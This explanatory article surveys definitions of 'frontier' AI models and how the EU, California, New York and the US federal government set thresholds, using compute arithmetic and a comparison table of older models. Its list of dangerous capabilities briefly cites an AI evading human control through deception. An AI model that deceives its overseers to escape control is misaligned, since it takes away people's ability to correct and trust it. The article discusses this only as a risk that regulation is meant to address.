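# What "frontier" means in AI model development, and what it says about artificial general intelligence

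## What do AI developers mean by a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies, governments and researchers use the term for the models behind the leading chatbots, coding assistants and research agents, mostly to distinguish a small top group from the many other models in use. There is no agreed boundary for that group. Some people mean the best models that currently exist, while others mean models capable enough to be dangerous, or models that took more than some very large amount of computing to build, so a model can meet one definition but not another.

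The term is also common in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Developers often present a new frontier model as a step toward AGI. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". But whether a model is at the frontier depends on how it compares with other models, while AGI is defined by comparison with people. A model could lead the field and still fall far short of human breadth, and if every model had human breadth, some would still be ahead of others.

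### Models, training and testing

Frontier models are a kind of foundation model, which is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many different tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that did much to establish this vocabulary, describes how developers usually build foundation models. They gather an enormous body of text and computer code and train the model to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. This simple exercise produces surprisingly broad abilities, from translation and summarising to writing programs, whereas a video recommendation system does only one task.

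Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues mention 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, as a level that perhaps no model had reached by mid-2023.

Training a model and releasing it are separate events, and a long time can pass between them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but Gopher's documentation suggests that DeepMind had developed it by December 2020. If so, outsiders had the wrong idea of what the best models could do for a year. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses "deployment" to mean making a model available, either inside a product or through an API, an interface that lets other people's software call the model. Some developers go further and publish a model's weights,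 the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. Publishing weights is hard to reverse and can happen by accident. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark tests a model together with its harness, the software that controls what information the model receives, what it retains and what actions it can take during the test. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. A language model with a calculator, a search engine and a few worked examples does much better than the same model unaided, and merely asking it to think step by step can raise its score. "The most capable model" therefore means the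 most capable combination of model and harness that anyone has tried, which makes every definition of the frontier somewhat imprecise.

### How an adjective became a category

Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched for the origin of the phrase in a dictionary, a news database and an index of academic papers. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it did have one for the adjective "frontier", meaning at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. The full phrase appeared around 2018, quite often in Chinese news sources. In March of that year, China Daily reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, wanted to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine described deep learning, the use of large neural networks, as frontier AI research. In 2019, the phrase appeared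 in academic papers by Chinese authors on medicine and finance. The finance paper included expert systems, which were already decades old, among its frontier technologies.

In all these cases "frontier" describes research or technology in general, not yet a class of models. The examples Nerlich found from 2018 concern fields of research, and the term "foundation model" dates only from 2021. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, dates the use of "frontier AI" for the foundation models behind chatbots to 2018, which therefore seems too early.

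No single company seems to have invented the category, so the rival claim, that OpenAI coined the term, is not much stronger. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, made that claim in October 2023, while complaining that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked for the source and pointed to a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues as the first proper definition he could find. Four of its 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and the others worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, think tanks and elsewhere. A paper by Shevlane and colleagues, with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had offered a looser definition two months earlier. Stilgoe was still roughly right about the term's origin, since people at or near the companies that build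 these models helped to write the early definitions.

The word spread quickly after that. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. Just before the Bletchley summit, *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023), an Associated Press report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, called frontier AI the latest buzzword.

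### The definitions of 2023 and 2024

Shevlane and colleagues "loosely" defined a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models, and that differs from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. Later definitions have mostly dropped the second condition, which is a pity because unfamiliar models are harder to predict, and this adds to the risk that more capable models can do more harm. A close copy of a well-studied model might score as high as an unfamiliar one but give much less cause for worry. Shevlane and colleagues concede in a footnote that computing the "average capability" would require many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

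Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities harmful enough to put the public at serious risk. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, evading human control through deception, attacking computer systems with unprecedented skill, and mass-producing disinformation tailored to each reader.

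The word "could" matters because the safeguards that Anderljung and colleagues propose, such as risk assessments and scrutiny by outside experts, have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. A definition that required proof of danger would apply too late. They expected surprises partly because particular abilities sometimes jump as developers add compute and data, even though overall performance tends to improve smoothly. Their examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but it is harder to dispute that nobody can test a foundation model on every task, or that users keep finding new abilities after release.

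Before testing, almost any strong model "could" be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators assume the next models to advance the state of the art could be dangerous enough to qualify as frontier models. They suggest identifying those models, at first, by their very large amounts of training compute. In practice, then, the risk-based definition depends on how a model compares with others and how much compute was used to train it.

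In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the foundation models then in use had reached the dangerous level, so they used the label "frontier" more for the next generation of models than for the best product on sale. Their definition also excludes narrow models, however dangerous. For example, it excludes a drug-discovery system that researchers set to search for toxic molecules, which produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A foundation model that someone could adapt to the same purpose would count. Anderljung and colleagues thought targeted laws would suit dangerous narrow models better, since the people who build them intend the harm or at least foresee it. They also admitted that the definition was not precise enough for regulators to use.

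On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and for sharing information with governments. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models without mentioning danger, as large models that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities go beyond those of "the most advanced existing models".

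Read literally, the Forum's definition is strange, because a model becomes one of the existing models as soon as it exists, and it cannot exceed itself. The wording fits a model still in training or on the day of its release. It would also fit only one company at a time, or perhaps a few that lead on different tasks, yet the Forum had four founders and required members to develop and deploy frontier models as it defined them. Presumably nobody meant the definition literally, and it reads more like a description of what the four companies were trying to build next.

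The wording from the Seoul summit of May 2024 fixes this. The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, according to Schuett, and the government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025. The text, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The word "match" means that a company that draws level with the leader counts too, and "systems" extends the definition to a model together with its tools. It is unclear whether "the most advanced models" means the single best model, the top three, or everything close to the top, so a company slightly behind the leader cannot tell from this definition whether its newest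 model is covered.

### What the word covers now

Newer definitions set a limit, measured in time, on how far behind a model may be. The Frontier Model Forum still describes frontier AI broadly as state-of-the-art general-purpose models. For membership, however, it now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately chose a wider definition than "current state of the art" so that more of the organisations able to contribute could take part. That is a good reason for a membership rule, but it means that a "frontier AI model" in this sense is not necessarily the best.

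*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition for a different purpose, which is to have independent auditors check the safety claims of leading AI companies. It counts a general-purpose model or system as "frontier" if it is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" in what it can do. Because this definition is so broad, the paper recommends two levels of audit. It recommends a basic level, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. For the companies closest to the top, it recommends a more demanding level in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word.

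The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum size or amount of training compute. Researchers at two Beijing institutions led the work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked in 2023 where the term came from. The definition covers specialised as well as general models, along with robots and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with relatively little human help. The boundary moves as technology improves, and it also depends on the tools, permissions and working environment that people give a system. The same model might be at the frontier when it has free use of a company's computers but behind it when it only answers questions. This is probably the most realistic of the current definitions, given how much these conditions matter, but it is nearly useless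 as a checklist.

AI companies use the word more loosely than these definitions allow. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all adopted it in their publications, as Schuett records, and Google DeepMind put it in the title of its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the founders of the Forum, so its 12-month rule is arguably the closest they have to a shared definition, but their marketing departments don't have to apply it. When a company calls a new model "frontier", readers can infer from the word alone that the company ranks it among the leading models, but not that it is the best or has passed a particular threshold.

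### The best, the dangerous and the large

Helen Toner and Timothy Fist offer the clearest way of sorting these definitions. They separate models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above some threshold of riskiness. They made this distinction in their write-up of a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security ran over one summer. Staff from OpenAI and Microsoft were technical contributors, and Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit at the time.

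The cutting-edge sense of "frontier" is relative, so the models it covers change as the field advances. In Toner and Fist's terms, it can be "thin" and cover only models with unprecedented abilities or scale, or "thicker" and include some models that trail behind. The Forum's founding definition is about as thin as possible, while the 12-month rule is thick.

Under a risk-based definition, by contrast, a model can still count as "frontier" when it is years out of date. Suppose a model from 2026 could talk an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. It would still be frontier in 2030, even if a hundred other models did everything better, because their improvement wouldn't make it less dangerous. The group of frontier models therefore tends to grow with every generation, though it might shrink if defences got better, for example if the ingredients became much harder to buy. Toner and Fist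 accept that severe risk is the reason for wanting to regulate these models, and that this makes a risk-based definition attractive. But they think it clashes with what people ordinarily mean by a frontier. They prefer the cutting-edge definition, and would use it mainly to give governments a better view of what developers are building.

The remaining definition is based on size. A model counts as frontier if its developer used more than a set amount of training compute. Compute is fairly easy to define and check, and it correlates closely with capability for a given type of model, so several governments have written such thresholds into law or policy. But compute is only an input, and as Anderljung and colleagues point out, better data and new algorithms can produce a leading model without record-breaking compute. A fixed threshold will also cover more and more models as training budgets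 grow. Toner and Fist expect compute to work as part of a definition but not on its own.

Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the definitions of "frontier model" in circulation in November 2026, after three more years of use, and still found no agreed one. Their white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, sorts the definitions into relative capability, capability combined with risk, training compute, and mixtures of capability and size. It also lists the view that the whole idea is hype.

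### Which models qualify?

The Forum's 12-month rule, applied on 5 December 2026, compares a candidate only with models that were already on wide release by 5 December 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so however good it is, it cannot displace another model from the frontier group before September 2027.

A model can meet this definition while trailing the leader by a wide margin. Suppose the best of the year-old models scores 50 on a broad test and today's leader scores 80. A new model that scores 52 is a frontier model because it beats everything that has been out for a year, even though it trails the leader by 28 points and a dozen other models may score between them. The year-old model that scores 50 also qualifies, because it beats all other models of that age. A new model that scores 49 doesn't qualify, because the year-old model beats it.

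In general, a model keeps the "frontier" label until a model at least as good has been widely available for twelve months. A frontier model can therefore be far behind the leader when the field is moving fast, but only slightly behind when progress is slow. Because the Forum accepts either ordinary benchmarks or high-risk assessments, a model with mediocre general scores might still qualify through, for example, its skill at finding flaws in software.

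The definitions classify some models differently. Old models are the best examples because their record is settled, so the table applies each definition to four models as of December 2021, as though the definition had existed then and ignoring all other models. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger language model, in May 2020. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2020, only predicts the structure of proteins. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, and it performed better than GPT-3 across a wide range of benchmarks.

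| Definition | BERT | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the most advanced existing models (Forum, 2023) | No | No | No | On the day of its announcement |
| Matches or exceeds the most advanced models (Seoul, 2024) | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Beats all others on wide release for 12 months (Forum, current) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No more than a year behind the state of the art (auditing paper, 2026) | No | Borderline | No | Yes |
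| At the frontier of a general or specialised domain (November 2026 report) | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety (July 2023) | No | No | No | Only until tested |
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | No |

No model qualifies under all seven. GPT-3 clearly qualifies under the 12-month rule, because nothing that had been out for a year was better. Under the "year behind" rule, the answer depends on whether the year starts when a better model is developed or when it becomes public. Gopher publicly overtook GPT-3 in December 2021, but if DeepMind had already developed it by December 2020, then GPT-3 was a full year behind a model that hardly anyone outside the company knew about. The difference matters in practice to Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to cover systems that companies use only internally.

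Gopher's entry in the risk row needs explanation. Gopher advanced the state of the art, so Anderljung and colleagues would have wanted regulators to treat it as possibly dangerous. But they later judged that even the models in use in mid-2023 did not appear to reach the level of danger they had in mind. AlphaFold 2 was a major advance in biology, but it fails every definition that requires generality. The compute row is empty because perhaps no model trained by 2023, let alone 2021, had reached 10^26 FLOP.

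### Objections to the word itself

Some critics want to drop the term rather than define it. In *The harms of terminology*, published in AI and Ethics, Helfrich (2024) urges readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Ravindran and colleagues summarise the bluntest version of the complaint, which is that frontier AI is hypothetical and hyped, and that talk of it shifts attention from AI's existing harms to speculation about human extinction. Stilgoe said much the same before the Bletchley summit. He called the risks on its agenda "mostly imaginary" and took part in a fringe event about policing, workers' rights, privacy and the climate. Nerlich also quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who pointed to systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that had proved inaccurate and prejudiced against women, people of colour and people with disabilities.

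The strength of the objection that "frontier" models are hypothetical depends largely on which sense of "frontier" the critic has in mind. The objection had real force against the risk-based definition in 2023, since Anderljung and colleagues were by their own account writing about dangers that deployed models did not yet appear to pose. It has less force now. The World Internet Conference report says that misuse, threats to reliable information and threats to critical systems have already turned into real harm to a considerable extent, although it still describes the conditions for catastrophe as poorly understood. The objection does not apply to the relative sense, because some model is always the best one.

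The complaint that the term draws attention away from existing systems is harder to answer, and people who defend the term partly agree with it. Anderljung and colleagues presented frontier regulation as part of a larger programme that should also urgently address the risks of existing systems. Toner and Fist warned that discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly do not come from the most advanced models, so a government that focused only on those models would neglect these harms.

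The Jacobin essay argues that in American history the idea of a frontier, of terrain up for grabs, worked as a "permission structure" for imperialism and exploitation, and could do so again. The essay, which also appears on Schneier on Security (2024), the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, recalls the gold miners of 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and could still stake private claims to the minerals they found. It argues that technology companies likewise test how much rule-breaking society will accept and hope that the law cannot keep up. It is difficult to say whether the frontier metaphor encourages that conduct. The definitions of 2023 used the word in nearly the opposite way, as a warning. Nerlich noticed both meanings and thought the word attracted attention because it suggests pioneering work and existential danger at once.

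The reply to all these critics is mostly practical. Policymakers need a name for a small, changing group of models, and the alternatives are less suitable. "General-purpose AI" emphasizes the breadth of what a model can do, and "foundation model" emphasizes its role as a base for other products, as Schuett explains. Neither term indicates how advanced a model is compared with others, and both would cover hundreds of unremarkable models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment and adds that governance should extend beyond them.

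This defence works for the relative sense and much less well for the risk-based one. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, points out that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning. "Frontier" ordinarily means the cutting edge, so a law that used the word to mean "dangerous" without defining it might fail to cover an old but dangerous model. Defining the word by a number brings a different problem, which the review illustrates with American export controls on "high-performance computers" from the 1990s. The threshold began at 195 million theoretical operations per second, but ordinary computers soon reached it. Officials had to raise it six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries.

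## How do governments decide which models count as frontier models?

Most governments that have set a threshold for frontier models base it on the amount of compute used in training. A developer whose model exceeds it takes on extra duties, regardless of what the model can do. The European Union, California and New York all have rules of this kind. The US federal government had one until 2025, and since June 2026 it has relied on a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems.

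### Why a law needs a line

A company can't comply with a law unless it can tell whether the law applies to it. The Seoul summit's phrase, "the most advanced models", is too vague for that, and a rival's release can suddenly change which models it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI written soon after September 2024, explains that when a statute leaves such a term undefined, some companies often comply needlessly out of caution, others break the law by accident, and the resulting litigation is expensive for everyone.

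Lawmakers usually decide what a rule covers by choosing a quantity to measure and a threshold value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets get closer supervision. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $251 billion. Bommasani and colleagues accept that any threshold will be arbitrary in this way, since most risks increase gradually.

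For AI, they identify four kinds of quantity a law could use: the size of the developer, the resources used to build the model (including compute), the model's results on tests, and its effect on the world, for example through its number of users. They advise starting with whichever matches the purpose of the law. For example, lawmakers who want to prevent cyberattacks should find out whether the model can carry them out. Nearly every government, however, started with compute.

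### Four rules based on compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used a broad description that covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the values adjusted during training) that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Until the Department of Commerce wrote technical rules, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations*, so the order was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

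The threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the order ended. California's legislature had already put it into SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A draft from May of that year would also have covered any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing in 2024, so that the bill would not miss dangerous models as training became more efficient. The final version dropped that clause. To avoid burdening cheap models, it covered a newly trained model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, fewer models of a given size would meet that condition.

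The EU's AI Act sets its line at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", chiefly those with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That definition alone would be as vague as the Seoul wording, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. Developers may contest the presumption, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the line after considering its data, its benchmark results and its reach, measured partly by whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such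 models. Biden's reporting rule, by contrast, covered general-purpose models only if they passed its compute line.

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later modifications. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must also publish and follow a full framework for managing catastrophic risk (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

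The revenue test is a little surprising, because three months earlier Bommasani and colleagues had advised against ordinary measures of company size. They argued that small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature itself warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Until such legislation passes, a start-up with little revenue could train the most capable model in the world and have lighter duties than an established company with a less capable one.

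New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the state amended in March 2026, now uses almost the same definitions as California's law. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million test. Both laws also define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, but New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities. It also gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

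### Counting the operations

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is a rule of thumb. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction.

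The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data. The Commission's guidelines allow either approach, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

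Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The design method gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer might train a model using 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is almost ten times the EU's threshold and 4% below California's. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and uses another 10% of the original compute. This raises the total to 1.056 × 10^26 operations, so the model becomes a frontier model in California.

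| Rule | Compute line | After the original run (9.6 × 10^25) | After fine-tuning (1.056 × 10^26) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Below | Probably above | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Above | Above | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Below | Above | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Below | Above | Enforcement from January 2027 |

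The hardware method gives the same answer if the developer used 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for eight million seconds, or about 93 days. But if utilisation was 42%, the original run used 1.008 × 10^26 operations, and the model was over California's threshold before any fine-tuning. The developer probably knows its utilisation quite precisely. An outsider who had to guess could easily be wrong by two percentage points, and so could not tell whether the model was over the threshold.

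In a "sparse" model, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and the formula should include only those. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active at a time, the original run would come to 9.6 × 10^24 operations, slightly under even the EU's threshold. Two models with the same advertised size and training text could therefore have different legal duties.

Under EU law, a company that fine-tunes another company's model can take on a provider's duties. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the invented model, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, so a company that used 10% of the original compute for fine-tuning would not take on those duties.

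### Is compute a good measure?

The best argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it while still budgeting for a model, before there is anything to test for abilities. SB 53 therefore covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26. EU providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 or expecting to, as PPC Land reports in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The invented model would pass the EU threshold about a tenth of the way through training, but its developer would have known months earlier that it would. Some duties only make sense with this much notice. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require a developer to handle its training data in a particular way if the developer learns only after release that the law applied.

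Developers can also measure compute fairly easily, but it is less clear whether outsiders can check the count. Companies that operate or monitor data centres may be able to, but others have to work from published details and guesses about utilisation. Outside checks matter because letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them can lead to very few complying. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to companies.

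The main argument against using compute is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, the thing lawmakers care about. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions built on layers of proxies tend to drift away from their purpose. Better algorithms are the most obvious cause. If a new training method achieved the same ability with half the operations, the invented model's successor would need 4.8 × 10^25 operations, or 5.28 × 10^25 with fine-tuning. It would be just as capable but stay well under California's threshold.

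Alibaba's QwQ-32B is probably a real example. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for the state of California, list it among the notable frontier models of March 2025, but California's later law would almost certainly leave it out. The model has about 32 billion parameters, so by the rule of thumb it would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 520 trillion to reach California's. The larger figure is thirteen times what the invented model used, so it is very unlikely that QwQ-32B came anywhere near it.

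Developers can also use compute after training. A model that works through a problem at length before answering often does better than one that answers at once, but this compute doesn't count toward the training total because it is used when people run the model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises a different problem, because the smaller model's own training total leaves out much of the compute behind it. The Commission's guidelines therefore add the stronger model's training compute, at least when deciding whether the smaller model passes the threshold of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model. For example, training a distilled model with 4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes only 4.8 × 10^22 operations, but the model would still count as general-purpose if the stronger model's training exceeded the threshold.

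Finally, training compute is the same whether a model sits unused in a laboratory or answers questions for a hundred million people.

Like Toner and Fist, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and they add that it may work best as a simple first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Some readers of their draft thought compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly, but everyone who commented on them accepted that they have significant flaws. The EU's rule is closer to this advice than California's. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can apply the rule to a model trained with less. California's SB 53 counts a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model even if it can do nothing dangerous.

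A fixed threshold also needs updating, and governments differ in how easily they can do it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York's law gives its regulators direct power to make rules. A US federal agency might find it harder, because changing a regulation can take several months or several years, and because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

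*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable, but the same argument would probably be weaker now. An agency that tried to define "frontier" without clear permission from Congress could expect a similar lawsuit and less deference from the court.

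Governments could instead define frontier models by how little regulators know about them. American chemicals law does something similar by treating any substance missing from an official list as new. A model would leave the category once regulators understood it well enough. This would bring back the idea of unfamiliarity from Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 definition, and it fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" fairly well. But someone would have to decide when a model had become familiar, and none of the four compute rules covers this.

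### A classified test of hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which uses the term "covered frontier model" and doesn't mention compute. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes "covered". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials.

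The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

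A test like this fits its purpose better than any compute threshold because it directly measures hacking ability, which is what the government is worried about. It can identify a small, efficient model that is good at breaking into computers and exclude a huge one that isn't. But the test requires a working model, so the order does not help with any risk that arises earlier in training. The test also misses other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

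The process is also classified, presumably to keep developers from training their models to the test and to keep anyone from using it as a guide to effective attacks. Those are sensible reasons, but secrecy means that independent researchers cannot reproduce the result and that a developer cannot work out its own position without asking the government. Under the EU's rule, a developer can do this with simple arithmetic, provided it uses honest figures.

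### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Most other information comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about meetings at the White House on 4 August.

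Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the fullest account, reports that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Several parts of the administration would share the work.

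If this is accurate, the government is again using the phrase that a legal definition is supposed to replace. The classified threshold may settle which models count for officials who can see it, but the companies seem less sure. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported that people familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal that developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. They thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part, but expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are roughly the companies most people would have named without a classified test.

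The reported exemption for open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds. Ramkumar, Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and others describe it as covering open models made by US companies. Axios reports a more general exclusion, including a clause that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Either way, if an open and a closed American model had the same score on the hacking test, only the open model would escape review, even though its developer could never recall it once released.

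The exemption has reasons besides security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models. Chinese developers were also never likely to submit their models to a voluntary American review. The consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, since it governs cooperation before release. He described restrictions on using Chinese models as a separate fight.

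People disagree about how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that developers have little real choice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and by 8 July it had permission for a broad launch. The Center says these steps together amount to licensing.

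Compulsory licensing would need a basis in statute, and Executive Order 14409 does not cite one. Just Security, a law and policy site, expects that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose licensing without that basis. Even if the government cannot require a licence under the order, it may have enough power under other laws to make refusal unattractive to developers. The events of June came before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence of that wider power than of how the framework works. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about the model.

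The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, a coalition from the left and the right was asking for its publication, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the questions that nobody outside could answer. A new federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work that month with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

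### Where generality comes in

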